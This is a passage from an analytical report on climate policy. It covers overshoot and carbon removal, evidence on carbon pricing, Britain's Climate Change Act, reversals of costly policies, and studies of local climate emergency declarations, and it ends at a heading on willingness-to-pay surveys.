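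The lowest-overshoot scenario requires removing and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, or about eight years of global emissions at the 2024 rate. Planting trees can remove some of it, but trees need land and can burn. Other methods are expensive and mostly small in scale. Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford University, compared the task to stopping a runaway train and backing it up. He called this the best hope but "absolutely not" likely, Borenstein reports for the Associated Press.

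UNEP's critics worry that such a plan could weaken the pressure for restraint. Climate Analytics complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that the September report hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. Climate Analytics helps run the Climate Action Tracker and campaigns for faster cuts, so it is not neutral, but the worry is reasonable. A government can approve a new gas field today and count on later taxpayers to pay for removing the carbon. McLaren and Corry would call this a promissory measure, at least where it relies on technology that nobody has used on a large scale.

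UNEP's new scenario, however, requires faster cuts from present governments. Emissions must fall by an average of 5.7 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0 per cent a year under the old benchmark, which started in 2019. IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, stresses that carbon removal has to come in addition to emission cuts. Every five years at current emissions adds about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air, which raises peak warming by around 0.1°C and increases the amount that has to be removed later.

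### Why projected warming has fallen since 2015

Before the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming, according to *UN report*, an Associated Press article published in The Independent in November 2025. UNEP now projects 2.8°C under current policies, more than 1°C lower. This large improvement is evidence against the claim that three decades of treating climate change as a risk achieved nothing.

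The size of the fall in projected warming depends on the starting point. UNEP puts projections at the time of the Paris summit at 3 to 3.5°C. That is close to its 2015 estimate for the pledges countries had made before the summit, so the fair comparison is with today's pledge-based projection of 2.6°C, which gives an improvement of 0.4 to 0.9°C.

Much of the improvement also seems to be several years old. From 2021 to 2024, the Climate Action Tracker projected 2.6°C of warming under current policies, and it now projects 2.7°C. It describes climate action as having "essentially stalled" for five years, with advances in some countries cancelled out by reversals in others. Projected warming if countries meet their net-zero promises has also fallen little. According to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), UNEP projected 2.2°C in 2021. The 2026 projection is only 0.1°C lower.

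Part of the fall since 2015 may be a correction of forecasts that were too high. Coal and oil use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected, which fits Hausfather and Peters's warning about the highest emissions scenario. In the 2025 edition, UNEP attributed a third of that year's 0.3°C improvement to its new method, a rare measurement of this kind of effect. It would be wrong to assume the same proportion for the whole decade. Revisions can also raise the projections, as the new estimates of past emissions did in 2026.

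Cheaper technology contributed. Scripps News reports that since the Paris Agreement, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast.

Policy also contributed. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. The American reversal is another indication, since it is projected to raise emissions in 2030 by almost 0.9 billion tonnes, which is an estimate of how much the abandoned policies would have cut. That is about 1.5 per cent of world emissions, a substantial effect for one country's policies but far smaller than the gap.

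It is hard to divide the fall among these causes because policy also made some of the technology cheap. Germany's renewable energy law guaranteed high prices for solar power when panels were expensive, which encouraged manufacturers to expand and helped bring costs down. German households therefore helped pay for the savings that a company in India may make by installing cheap panels today.

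## Evaluations of climate policies that imposed costs

Carbon prices come closer to restraint than solar subsidies do, because they make burning fossil fuels more expensive. A government can tax each tonne of carbon dioxide, or issue a limited number of emission permits and let companies trade them, so the market sets the price.

### What carbon prices achieved

Emissions rise and fall with the weather, fuel prices and the economy, so a fall after a new carbon tax is weak evidence that the tax caused it. Researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without the tax, usually with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that have the policy with the change in places that don't. Suppose two similar provinces each emit 100 million tonnes a year and one introduces a carbon tax. Five years later it emits 90 million tonnes and the other emits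 96 million. If both would otherwise have followed the same path, the tax lowered annual emissions by 6 million tonnes, or about 6 per cent.

When no single place is similar enough to serve as a comparison, researchers can combine several. Julius Andersson compared Sweden with a weighted average of other rich countries, choosing the weights so that the average matched Sweden's transport emissions before Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991. He estimated that the tax lowered transport emissions by 6.3 per cent in an average year, a result that *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025) includes in its review of the evidence.

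Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, combined the results of 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. On average, introducing a carbon price lowered emissions by 10.4 per cent compared with the estimated path without it. This average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Using only estimates with adequate statistical power, the researchers found an average reduction of 6.8 per cent. They also judged that 46 per cent of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but excluding these hardly changed the average.

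The size of the cut had little to do with the price, as four of the schemes show.

| Scheme | Average price per tonne during the studies | Estimated change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese regional pilot markets | Under $8 | −13.1% |
| EU carbon market | $20 | −7.3% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | $18 | −5.4% |
| Power plant market in the northeastern United States | $3 | About −21% |

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues do not conclude that the price is irrelevant. Within a single scheme, raising the price should cut emissions further, and it did in Sweden and Britain. But Chinese companies could cut emissions more cheaply than European ones, and the American market opened around the time that shale gas became cheap, making coal easy to replace. A price of $3 a tonne cannot have required much sacrifice from anyone. The largest percentage cut in the table is therefore weak evidence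 of costly restraint, even if the policy caused all of it.

Evidence on high prices is scarce, because fewer than ten of the studies covered schemes with an average price above $30 a tonne. Many of the estimates also apply only to the industries a scheme covers. The EU market covers about 38 per cent of emissions in the participating countries, so a 7.3 per cent cut in those emissions would lower the countries' total by less than 3 per cent.

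### Searching for large cuts

Most evaluations begin with a well-known policy, so researchers rarely examine obscure ones. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) instead looked first for sudden drops in emissions and then for policies that might explain them.

"Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions" studied buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries, which together produced 81 per cent of world emissions in 2019. It modelled how each sector's emissions should have developed, given the country's economic output, population, weather and previous trend, and used other countries as a control group. An algorithm then searched every year from 2000 to 2020 for breaks, meaning large drops that the model could not explain. It found 69, with an average fall of 19.4 per cent. In 63 cases, the country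 had adopted or tightened at least one climate policy within about two years of the break. The paper estimated the total cut at 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Matching breaks to policies is the weakest step. The database held about 1,500 policies, roughly nine for each sector of each country over 25 years. If governments had spread them evenly, a window of two years on either side of a random date would contain almost two policies on average. Many of the 63 matches could therefore be coincidences, although the researchers' checks with other statistical methods make it unlikely that the breaks themselves arose by chance.

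The study's method could miss any emissions cut smaller than 4.5 to 13 per cent, depending on the case, so the study does not show that more than 1,400 policies failed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb, an energy economist at University College London, called the study the most sophisticated to date but objected that it left out the combined effect of thousands of smaller measures.

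The results suggest that costs matter. Only taxes did about as well alone as in combination with other policies. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs coincided with emissions cuts of about 13 per cent when used alone and 32 per cent when combined with other policies. Stechemesser and colleagues found no large cuts after subsidies alone in the electricity sectors of rich countries. In developing countries, subsidies alone accounted for two-thirds of the large cuts in electricity, but there were very few cases.

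Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, tried to capture small measures as well. They counted 3,917 policies that 43 countries adopted between 2000 and 2022, and tested whether a country's emissions per unit of economic output fell faster as its policies accumulated. Their model allows for permanent differences between countries and for shocks that affected them all in the same year. In its basic form, 100 additional policies are associated with about 5 per cent lower emissions per unit of output. By setting the number of policies to zero, they estimated that emissions in 2022 would have been 3.1 billion tonnes higher without climate policy.

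This figure may credit climate laws with reductions they didn't cause, since a government that passes many of them may also have voters who would buy efficient cars anyway. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their method supports weaker causal claims than the search for breaks. The count also gives an information campaign the same weight as a carbon tax and does not record repeals. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what climate policies of every kind may have achieved, but we can't tell from it how much of that came from policies that imposed costs.

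Two recent OECD reviews also find that climate policies modestly reduce emissions. *The effects of climate policies on emissions* (2025) covers 187 studies and reports a median reduction of about 5 per cent a year compared with no policy. *What makes climate change mitigation policies work?* (2026) finds that economic, regulatory and information policies had similar effects. National income and oil prices explained little of the variation, and the OECD researchers suspect that enforcement and administrative capacity explain more.

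### What emitters pay

Carbon prices now apply to just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average of nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The average was about $10 in 2016. There are 87 schemes, seven more than a year earlier. Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* lists India, Japan and Vietnam among the countries with new schemes.

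If every carbon pricing scheme cut the emissions it covers by 6.8 to 10.4 per cent, the schemes would together prevent about 1.2 to 2 billion tonnes a year. This assumption is generous, because nobody has evaluated most of them. UNEP puts the emissions gap for 2035 at 16 billion tonnes.

Many emitters also pay less than the official price. Governments raised $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, or about $6 for each tonne covered. Much of the difference is due to governments giving companies free permits. A company with free permits can still gain by cutting emissions and selling the permits it no longer needs, but it pays nothing for the emissions they cover.

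Governments spend far more on making fossil fuels cheaper than they raise from carbon prices. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put subsidies for fossil fuel use at about $620 billion in 2023, nearly six times what carbon prices raised in 2025. In 2022, when fuel prices jumped, the subsidies exceeded $1 trillion. The International Monetary Fund's figure for 2022 is about $7 trillion, but most of that is the estimated damage from pollution and warming that fuel users do not pay for. The IEA figure is the better comparison because it covers measures that hold down the price people pay.

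Plans for fossil fuel production are a more direct test of restraint, since a government that limits extraction gives up income. The 2025 Production Gap Report, by the Stockholm Environment Institute and two partner organisations, found that governments planned to produce more than twice as much coal, oil and gas in 2030 as would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and 77 per cent more than would be consistent with 2°C. Of the 20 large producers in the report, 17 planned to increase production of at least one of these fuels. A government can thus tax emissions from its own factories while expanding its exports of coal or gas.

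### Britain's Climate Change Act

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 is the strongest example of legally binding climate risk management. Parliament passed it with a handful of votes against. The government must set each five-year carbon budget about 12 years in advance and publish plans for meeting it. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports every year on progress. This process resembles the cycle of assessing, acting, monitoring and revising that the IPCC recommends.

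Courts have enforced the duty to plan. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. But the act binds ministers and does not itself charge any company or household, and nobody pays a fine if emissions exceed the cap. The costs come from other laws that ministers adopt to stay within the budgets.

British emissions in 2024 were less than half their 1990 level, and the country met its first three carbon budgets. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, the Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings writes that emissions have fallen by almost 42 per cent since the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. The act can't account for all of this, because emissions were already falling before it passed. The Climate Change Committee attributed the comfortable margin by which Britain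 met the third budget mainly to outside events, including the pandemic.

Electricity provides the best evidence of restraint. In 2013 the British government added a tax on the carbon in fuel burned by power stations, on top of the EU carbon price, and by 2015 the tax had reached £18 a tonne. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.4 tonnes, so the tax added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £7 to that of gas power, which was often enough to make gas the cheaper fuel. Coal supplied about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012 and 5 per cent in 2018, and the last coal plant closed in 2024.

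Stechemesser and colleagues found large, abrupt drops in emissions from British electricity in 2015 and 2016. They note that the carbon tax coincided with stricter air pollution rules, support for renewable energy and the announcement of a coal phase-out, so it was not solely responsible. Even so, some plants closed earlier because of a cost the government had deliberately imposed, which meets the definition of costly restraint.

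The record is much weaker outside electricity. INET Oxford's *Our climate policy explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded* reports that researchers found no large policy-related cut in British emissions in other sectors. Successive governments even gave drivers relief by freezing fuel duty from 2011 and cutting it by 5 pence a litre in 2022, although the Climate Change Act was in force throughout.

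The later budgets will affect households more directly. In June 2026 the government accepted the committee's advice to cut emissions by 87 per cent from 1990 levels by 2040. Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040* reports that the committee expects people to replace boilers with heat pumps, switch to electric cars, and eat less meat and dairy. Holder's *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target* reports that the House of Commons approved the budget comfortably. The Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it.

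The act no longer has the support of all the main parties. In October 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. Ward (2025) criticises this pledge in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose repeal on 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026), but he dropped the motion the night before. Heylings notes that Bowie had just joined his party's front bench, and this procedure is for backbenchers, so the withdrawal need not mean that the party had changed its mind.

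The act has lasted through several Conservative governments and the gas price shock of 2022, but no government has yet been elected on a promise to repeal it.

### Which policies lasted

Other governments have already withdrawn or delayed costly climate policies. The table compares some of the best-known cases.

| Policy and starting year | Who paid most directly | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish carbon tax, 1991 | Drivers and households | Remained in force |
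| EU carbon market, 2005 | Power companies and factories | Remained in force, with a tighter limit |
| British Columbia carbon tax, 2008 | Drivers, households and companies | Ended for consumers in 2025 |
| US greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, from 2010 | Carmakers and car buyers | Repealed in 2026; lawsuits continue |
| Australian carbon price, 2012 | Power companies and industry | Repealed in 2014 |
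| Canadian fuel charge, 2019 | Drivers and households | Ended in 2025 |
| US clean energy tax credits, expanded in 2022 | Taxpayers | Largely cut back in 2025 |
| EU carbon market for heating and road fuels, planned for 2027 | Drivers and households | Postponed to 2028 |

Canada's fuel charge rose from 20 to 80 Canadian dollars a tonne in five years. The government returned about 90 per cent of the money to households, and most received more in rebates than they paid. Even so, Mark Carney, who had warned insurers about climate risk as governor of the Bank of England, reduced the charge to zero soon after becoming prime minister in March 2025. He kept the separate carbon price for large industrial emitters. World revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20 per cent that year, mainly because of the Canadian cut, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets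 strengthen*.

The European Union was also more willing to impose carbon costs on industry than on households. Member governments tightened the original carbon market after years of very low prices. In 2023 they agreed to create a second market for petrol, diesel and heating fuels, but in late 2025, before households had paid anything under it, they postponed its start by a year. That delay is a much smaller concession than a repeal.

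In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it used this finding about risk to justify its limits on emissions. The endangerment finding was the legal basis for vehicle standards under three presidents (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*). On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed both the finding and the vehicle standards.

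*19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the EPA relied mainly on legal arguments and did not try to prove that warming is harmless. The agency claims that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to protect the global climate. A government can therefore remove the duty to act on climate science without disputing most of that science. If the Supreme Court agrees with the EPA, a later president could not restore the standards without a new law from Congress.

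A group of 17 health and environmental organisations sued within a week, CBS News' *Trump administration sued over reversal of key climate finding* reports, and 24 states joined a second case in March. By mid-August the appeals court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

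Congress had already cut back the clean energy support in the 2022 climate law. A July 2025 law ended tax credits for electric cars that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year. It also gave developers of wind and solar farms much less time to qualify for tax credits. Congress made these cuts even though the subsidies had not required any industry to do less and many of the new factories were in districts that had elected Republicans.

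Climate policy costs seem harder to keep when people see them every time they buy fuel than when they reach people through electricity prices. Canada and the EU protected households while continuing to charge industry, and Britain taxed coal power while freezing fuel duty. Sweden, the main exception, introduced its carbon tax at a low rate as part of a reform that also cut income taxes, then raised it over many years. Even there, governments lowered other fuel taxes after prices jumped in 2022. Australia is also an exception, since its carbon price fell mainly on large companies but lasted only two years.

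Support from rival parties may matter more. The Swedish tax and, until recently, the British act had it, while the Australian and American policies did not. The EU market is further protected because repeal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments. But with so few cases, these explanations are hard to separate, and a policy may win cross-party support because it costs voters little.

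Differences in framing explain even less of the pattern. The endangerment finding and the Climate Change Act both rested on assessments of risk, but only the Act has survived so far. Sweden's tax, adopted largely as ordinary fiscal policy, has lasted longest. These cases are evidence against the claim that treating climate change as a risk is enough to make costly policy last, but they do not show that such policy always fails when fuel prices rise or a new party takes office.

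### Restraint and cheaper technology

The IEA's Global Energy Review for 2025 estimated that solar and wind power, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps added since 2019 were preventing 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 7 per cent of energy-related emissions. That is more than the generous estimate of 1.2 to 2 billion tonnes for carbon pricing. The two figures overlap because a carbon price can lead a company to build a wind farm, so we can't add them together or calculate restraint's exact share. But substitution probably accounts for most of the recent progress.

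Substitution on this scale became possible because the alternatives became cheap. Solar electricity and battery packs both cost about 90 per cent less than in 2010. The price of solar panels has fallen fairly steadily, by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level.

Early subsidies paid for many of those doublings. At the end of 2010 Germany had over 40 per cent of the world's solar capacity, nearly all of it built under the renewable energy law. Without those panels, there would have been a little less than one fewer doubling, and by the simple rule the price that year would have been about 20 per cent higher. This estimate understates the role of subsidies, because governments in Spain, Italy, Japan and elsewhere had paid for most of the other panels.

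Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik examined why the cost of solar modules fell by 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall to private research, larger factories and manufacturing experience. Growing markets encourage all three, and the researchers concluded that policies to create such markets had been central to the fall. China's support for its manufacturers then helped lower costs further. Climate policy deserves less credit for batteries, because electronics companies developed lithium-ion cells for cameras, phones and laptops long before many people bought electric cars.

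German households paid for renewable energy through a surcharge on their electricity bills. It peaked in 2017 at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year before tax for a home that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours. In 2022, when energy prices were soaring, the government removed the surcharge from bills and paid the cost from public funds instead. It kept the policy itself and continued to make the 20-year payments it had guaranteed to the owners of solar panels and wind turbines.

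Restraint is still needed where substitutes are scarce or expensive, as in cement and long-haul aviation. Even very high carbon prices might not be enough to reach net zero. In the OECD simulations in *Estimating the CO2 emission and revenue effects of carbon pricing*, a price of about €1,000 a tonne by the late 2030s does not achieve it unless replacing fossil fuels also becomes much easier. That price is more than fifty times the average that governments now charge on the emissions they cover, and many governments have struggled to keep much lower prices on petrol and heating.

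## Studies of what followed climate emergency declarations

Few governments that imposed carbon prices justified them as an emergency response, so what happened to those prices is weak evidence about the effects of emergency language. Since 2016, more than two thousand councils and a few national parliaments have formally declared a climate emergency.

### How the declarations spread

Darebin, a local council in Melbourne, made the first climate emergency declaration on 5 December 2016. The next year it adopted a plan "to restore a safe climate at emergency speed", though Darebin City Council (2019) admitted that councils do not "hold all the levers". In May 2017 Darebin took a motion to the association of Victoria's 79 councils. The motion ranked climate change among the gravest threats to humans and civilisation and called for an "emergency mode of action". It passed with 77 per cent of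 voting councils in favour, according to the campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration.

Other places were slow to follow. Local governments had made 26 declarations by the end of 2018 and 919 a year later, according to *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021). The IPCC had published its report on 1.5°C in October 2018, and school strikes and Extinction Rebellion's protests followed. Britain accounted for 445 of the first 1,000 declarations. Campaigners have since counted 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries that have made declarations, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *UK*.

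### What a typical declaration commits a council to

Most declarations require little of the councils that pass them. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues coded 300 texts from 24 countries by intended outcome and could not link 17 per cent to any. Only ten included arrangements or requests for funding, and seven included promises to move away from fossil fuels, mainly by selling investments in them. In the German town of Villingen-Schwenningen, officials suggested that a declaration "would not hurt".

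British declarations were more specific. Harvey-Scholes (2019) looked at 249 of them and found information on 237. He published the results in *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation?*, a university blog post that was not peer-reviewed.

| What the text contains | 300 declarations in 24 countries | 237 British declarations |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to draw up a plan | 19% | 89% |
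| A target or deadline for emissions | 9% | 67% |
| A call for higher levels of government to act | 13% | 57% |

The two counts differ partly because the researchers used different categories. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues counted only targets that a council set for its own city, and many councils had only endorsed a national target. British councils also declared emergencies during a national campaign, and most of their deadlines were for 2030.

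A council cannot give itself emergency powers. In Britain, ministers can issue emergency regulations under a 2004 law, but these lapse after 30 days, so they would be little use against a problem that lasts decades. English councils also need a local referendum to raise council tax above a limit that ministers set. This explains why so many British declarations included a letter to the national government, usually asking for powers and money.

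*What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* (Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser, 2021) contrasts these declarations with the response to Covid-19, in which powerful national governments suspended people's freedoms. The researchers interviewed 16 academics, policymakers and campaigners about declarations in London. The interviewees saw the declarations as statements of intent, political gestures and ways to stimulate local action, often all at once. The study explains why boroughs declared an emergency but did not measure what they did afterwards.

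### Plans, targets and money

A declaration could lead to a plan, a stricter target, a larger budget or more staff, and eventually to lower emissions. Researchers know most about plans, which are easy to find and easy to write.

In Victoria, 34 of the 39 councils that declared a climate emergency between 2016 and 2022 then wrote a dedicated climate plan. These figures come from *Climate emergency declarations by local governments – what comes next?*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study summarised in Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*. The researchers checked 38 plans for five features, including emission cuts, adaptation and social justice. Thirty mentioned all five, though often only briefly. Since the study covers only councils that declared an emergency, we can't tell how many would have written a plan anyway.

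*Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) compares Victorian councils that had declared a climate emergency with others in the state. The researchers used a language model to search more than 90 policy documents for signs of a "climate emergency mode", and found more of them where councils had declared an emergency. They conclude that declarations go "beyond symbolic politics". Hicks used the same tool in the same state for a master's thesis, *Computational Analysis of Climate Policy* (2025). Hicks found that councils that had declared an emergency were more likely to have a recent policy specifically about climate, and that their policies focused more on urgency and fairness.

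Hicks's first finding is the more useful one, because a council that has just declared an emergency will probably write about urgency in its next plan, whatever it intends to do. Both studies also compare documents from one point in time, so the councils may have differed before any of them declared an emergency.

The evidence on targets is harder to interpret. By February 2021, 105 Italian cities had declared a climate emergency, 36 of which had not previously taken part in local climate planning. About a quarter aimed for carbon neutrality in their declarations, but far fewer did so in their climate plans, which generally had weaker emission targets. The declarations may show that cities had become more ambitious if the plans came first, but if the plans came later, councillors had promised more than they were ready to put in a plan.

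In May 2019, Constance became the first German municipality to declare a climate emergency, and almost 70 others followed by October. The research institute IÖW surveyed these municipalities online and found that most had not been very active on climate before and many had precarious budgets. Many of the declarations were soft, but some required officials to check every council measure for its climate effects. Such a check could lead to real restraint if councillors turned down a profitable project because of it, but the survey shows only that some councils had adopted or planned the checks.

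Swedish councillors were more cautious about what they signed. In Lund, a majority acknowledged "a global climate emergency" but voted down a proposal to make this the starting point for the city's climate measures, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Sweden first Nordic country to enter map of global climate emergency movement*. *Slow Emergency but Urgent Action?* (Henman, Shabb and Mccormick, 2023) studied Lund, Malmö and Kalmar and found that people saw the political effects as limited and mostly symbolic, though the cities' strategies had many features of an emergency approach, at least implicitly. The thesis behind the paper, *Slow Emergency* (Henman, 2022), drew on 14 interviews and a review of the strategies. It found that the cities did not give climate priority over other goals, and that local people saw a gap between the goals and what the cities did. A four-page policy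 brief by Mccormick and Diamant (2026) covers the Swedish experience for general readers.

None of these studies reports how much a council's climate budget or staff grew after it declared an emergency. This is a serious gap because, of the four outcomes, money is the first that requires a council to give something up. Most councils would have to take it from services residents already use.

### Why nobody has measured the effect on emissions

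No published study appears to compare emissions in places that declared a climate emergency with emissions in a control group. Darebin shows why a control group matters. According to the council's account in Climate Emergency Declaration's *Australia*, a council scheme helped 2,200 residents and businesses install solar panels, and solar production in the area more than doubled in four years. But rooftop solar capacity also more than doubled across Australia between 2016 and 2020, so Darebin might have seen much of this growth without the declaration.

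The closest thing to a controlled test is Maennig and Rohde's working paper *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?* (2025). They used the difference-in-differences method to compare electric car registrations from 2015 to 2023 in German districts with and without declarations, and found no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that a declaration prompts residents to buy greener products, but it doesn't rule out an effect on council buildings or planning decisions. Buying an electric car also isn't necessarily restraint.

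Studies of how declarations affect emissions face a selection problem because councils choose whether to declare an emergency. Those that do may already have greener voters, more experienced staff or falling emissions. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues found that 24 per cent of the declarations they coded cited the council's own history of environmental commitment. If such councils later cut emissions, that existing commitment may explain both the declaration and the cuts.

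Regional climate alliances, which help councils plan and share staff expertise, may have encouraged some Victorian councils to declare a climate emergency, but they can't explain much of the difference between councils that declared and those that didn't, because most councils in both groups were members. The fact that 38 of the 39 declaring councils belonged to an alliance is often used to argue for a selection effect. However, the alliances covered 70 of the state's 79 councils in 2017, according to Climate Emergency Declaration, so we would expect about 35 of the 39 to be members even if declarations had nothing to do with membership. Assuming that membership stayed the same, about 97 per cent of the declaring councils were members, compared with 80 per cent of the rest.

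*Where Ambition Leads To More Action*, by the climate charity Carbon Copy, reports that emissions per person fell by 9.3 per cent between 2017 and 2019 in British areas with a net-zero target for 2030, and by 5.9 per cent in areas with a target for 2050. The charity says it cannot prove cause and effect. A causal link is unlikely because British councils made most of their declarations between December 2018 and October 2019, according to IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action*, and few of the new plans can have had much effect on emissions by the end of 2019. The areas with stricter targets were probably cutting emissions faster already.

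Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Many of the German and Italian newcomers had done little before, so a simple comparison with more experienced cities could hide an improvement.

A good study would collect several years of emissions data from before and after the declarations. Suppose emissions in places that declared an emergency fell by 4 per cent in the two years before the declaration and 6 per cent in the two years after, while emissions elsewhere fell by 2 per cent and then 4 per cent over the same periods. Emissions fell by 2 percentage points more in the declaring places both before and after, so the estimated effect of declaring is zero. The fairest comparison would be between councils that narrowly passed a motion and councils that narrowly rejected one, since they are likely to have similar voters and politics.

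*Climate change and mental health* reports that 95 per cent of local authorities in Britain have declared a climate emergency, which leaves few councils to use as a control group. Researchers could instead compare early declarers with late ones, but only for the short time before the late ones declared.

Any effect may also be too small to detect. Harvey-Scholes found that a council's own buildings, vehicles and services generally produce less than 5 per cent of the emissions in its area. If a declaration led a council to cut its own emissions by an extra fifth, the area's emissions would fall by less than 1 per cent. A cold winter or a factory closure could change the total by more than that.

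Studies of other city policies show that this kind of research is possible. *Do municipal efforts 'move the needle' in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* compared American cities' emissions in 2010 and 2015. It found that completing an inventory of local emissions led to significantly lower emissions from homes. With data for only two years, the researchers could not check whether the cities had followed similar trends beforehand. Nobody seems to have looked for a similar effect from climate emergency declarations, which are far better known than emissions inventories.

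### National declarations

National governments have more power than councils, but few have declared an emergency. *The making of a climate emergency response* (Davidson, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) counted seven national declarations, compared with at least 1,217 local ones.

The British House of Commons approved a motion declaring a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, without a formal vote. The motion did not activate any emergency powers. Parliament passed a net-zero law within two months, but ministers had already requested the advice behind that law the previous October, and the advice came out the day after the motion. The motion may have made it easier for politicians to accept that advice.

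Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019. The next day the government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline, which it owned. When New Zealand declared an emergency in December 2020, it also promised a carbon-neutral public sector by 2025 and a NZ$200 million fund to help replace coal boilers and buy electric vehicles. Taxpayers bore this cost, and the declaration did not require any private industry to do less.

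### Symbols and leverage

An environmental law charity reviewed British councils and found many cases in which "the action does not match the rhetoric", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*. Many councils had targets but no milestones or monitoring. The charity warned that climate emergency declarations could become "worthless political statements". Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues also worry that councillors may treat the declaration itself as the decisive action and feel no need to do more.

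Defenders reply that a public promise gives campaigners something to hold councillors to. Henman and colleagues found that the Swedish statements had strengthened the climate movement to some extent. Brokow-Loga and Krüger (2023) found that German municipalities continued business as usual in some respects but also gave political impetus to change. *Crisis as catalyst?* argues that researchers should look for diffuse changes in how local institutions work, instead of only tracking policy progress. That is reasonable for a movement that aims to change politics, but claims of diffuse effects are hard to disprove, and a council can reorganise its committees without reducing fuel use.

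Airport expansion is a better test of a declaration's leverage because refusing it has a real cost. Two councils that declared climate emergencies in 2019 made different decisions. In 2020, North Somerset Council refused to let Bristol Airport expand, partly because of emissions, but national government planning inspectors overturned the refusal in 2022. Leeds City Council approved in principle a new terminal for its local airport in 2021.

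Declarations are also easy to withdraw. Climate Emergency Declaration reports that a handful of the more than 600 British councils with declarations have begun to rescind or review them since early 2025. Durham County Council, controlled by Reform UK, rescinded its declaration in July 2025 and proposed declaring a "care emergency" over social care instead. This looks like the competition between emergencies that Oels described. Opponents evidently thought the declaration was worth attacking, which suggests it had some political value, but they could rescind it without repealing any costly limit.

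The defenders' case is strongest on agendas and plans, particularly in places that had little climate policy before. The critics have the better evidence on costly restraint, but emissions studies are lacking, so nobody has shown that the effect is zero.

### Whether declarations test securitization

Most climate emergency declarations are not real attempts at securitization. Most councils used the language of threat but then proposed a plan, a committee or a public consultation, which are tools of risk management and ordinary politics. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They found no undemocratic measures in the 300 texts and wrote that a declaration "is not evidence of securitisation".

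These cases can be left out because most of the councils asked for nothing exceptional. Leaving them out because no drastic action followed would be circular. Darebin's 2017 motion comes closer to a genuine attempt at macrosecuritization because it described a threat to civilisation and demanded an emergency response from every level of government. But it had to persuade the state and federal governments, and neither adopted emergency measures to cut emissions, so it should count as a failed attempt.

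The declarations do test the weaker claim that calling climate change an emergency is enough to make a government accept costly limits. The Canadian pipeline and the Leeds terminal are clear counterexamples. These cases do not show what would happen if a national government declared an emergency and used its powers to demand sacrifices. Some European governments came closer to doing that during the gas shortage of 2022.

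## Surveys and referendums on paying for climate action

Most climate emergency declarations called for no sacrifice from residents. But pollsters have asked people around the world whether they would pay to limit warming, and voters in a few places have decided on an actual charge. Majorities in most countries are worried about the climate, but willingness to pay varies greatly with the question, and many people who accept the general idea of paying reject a particular charge.

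### A survey of 125 countries

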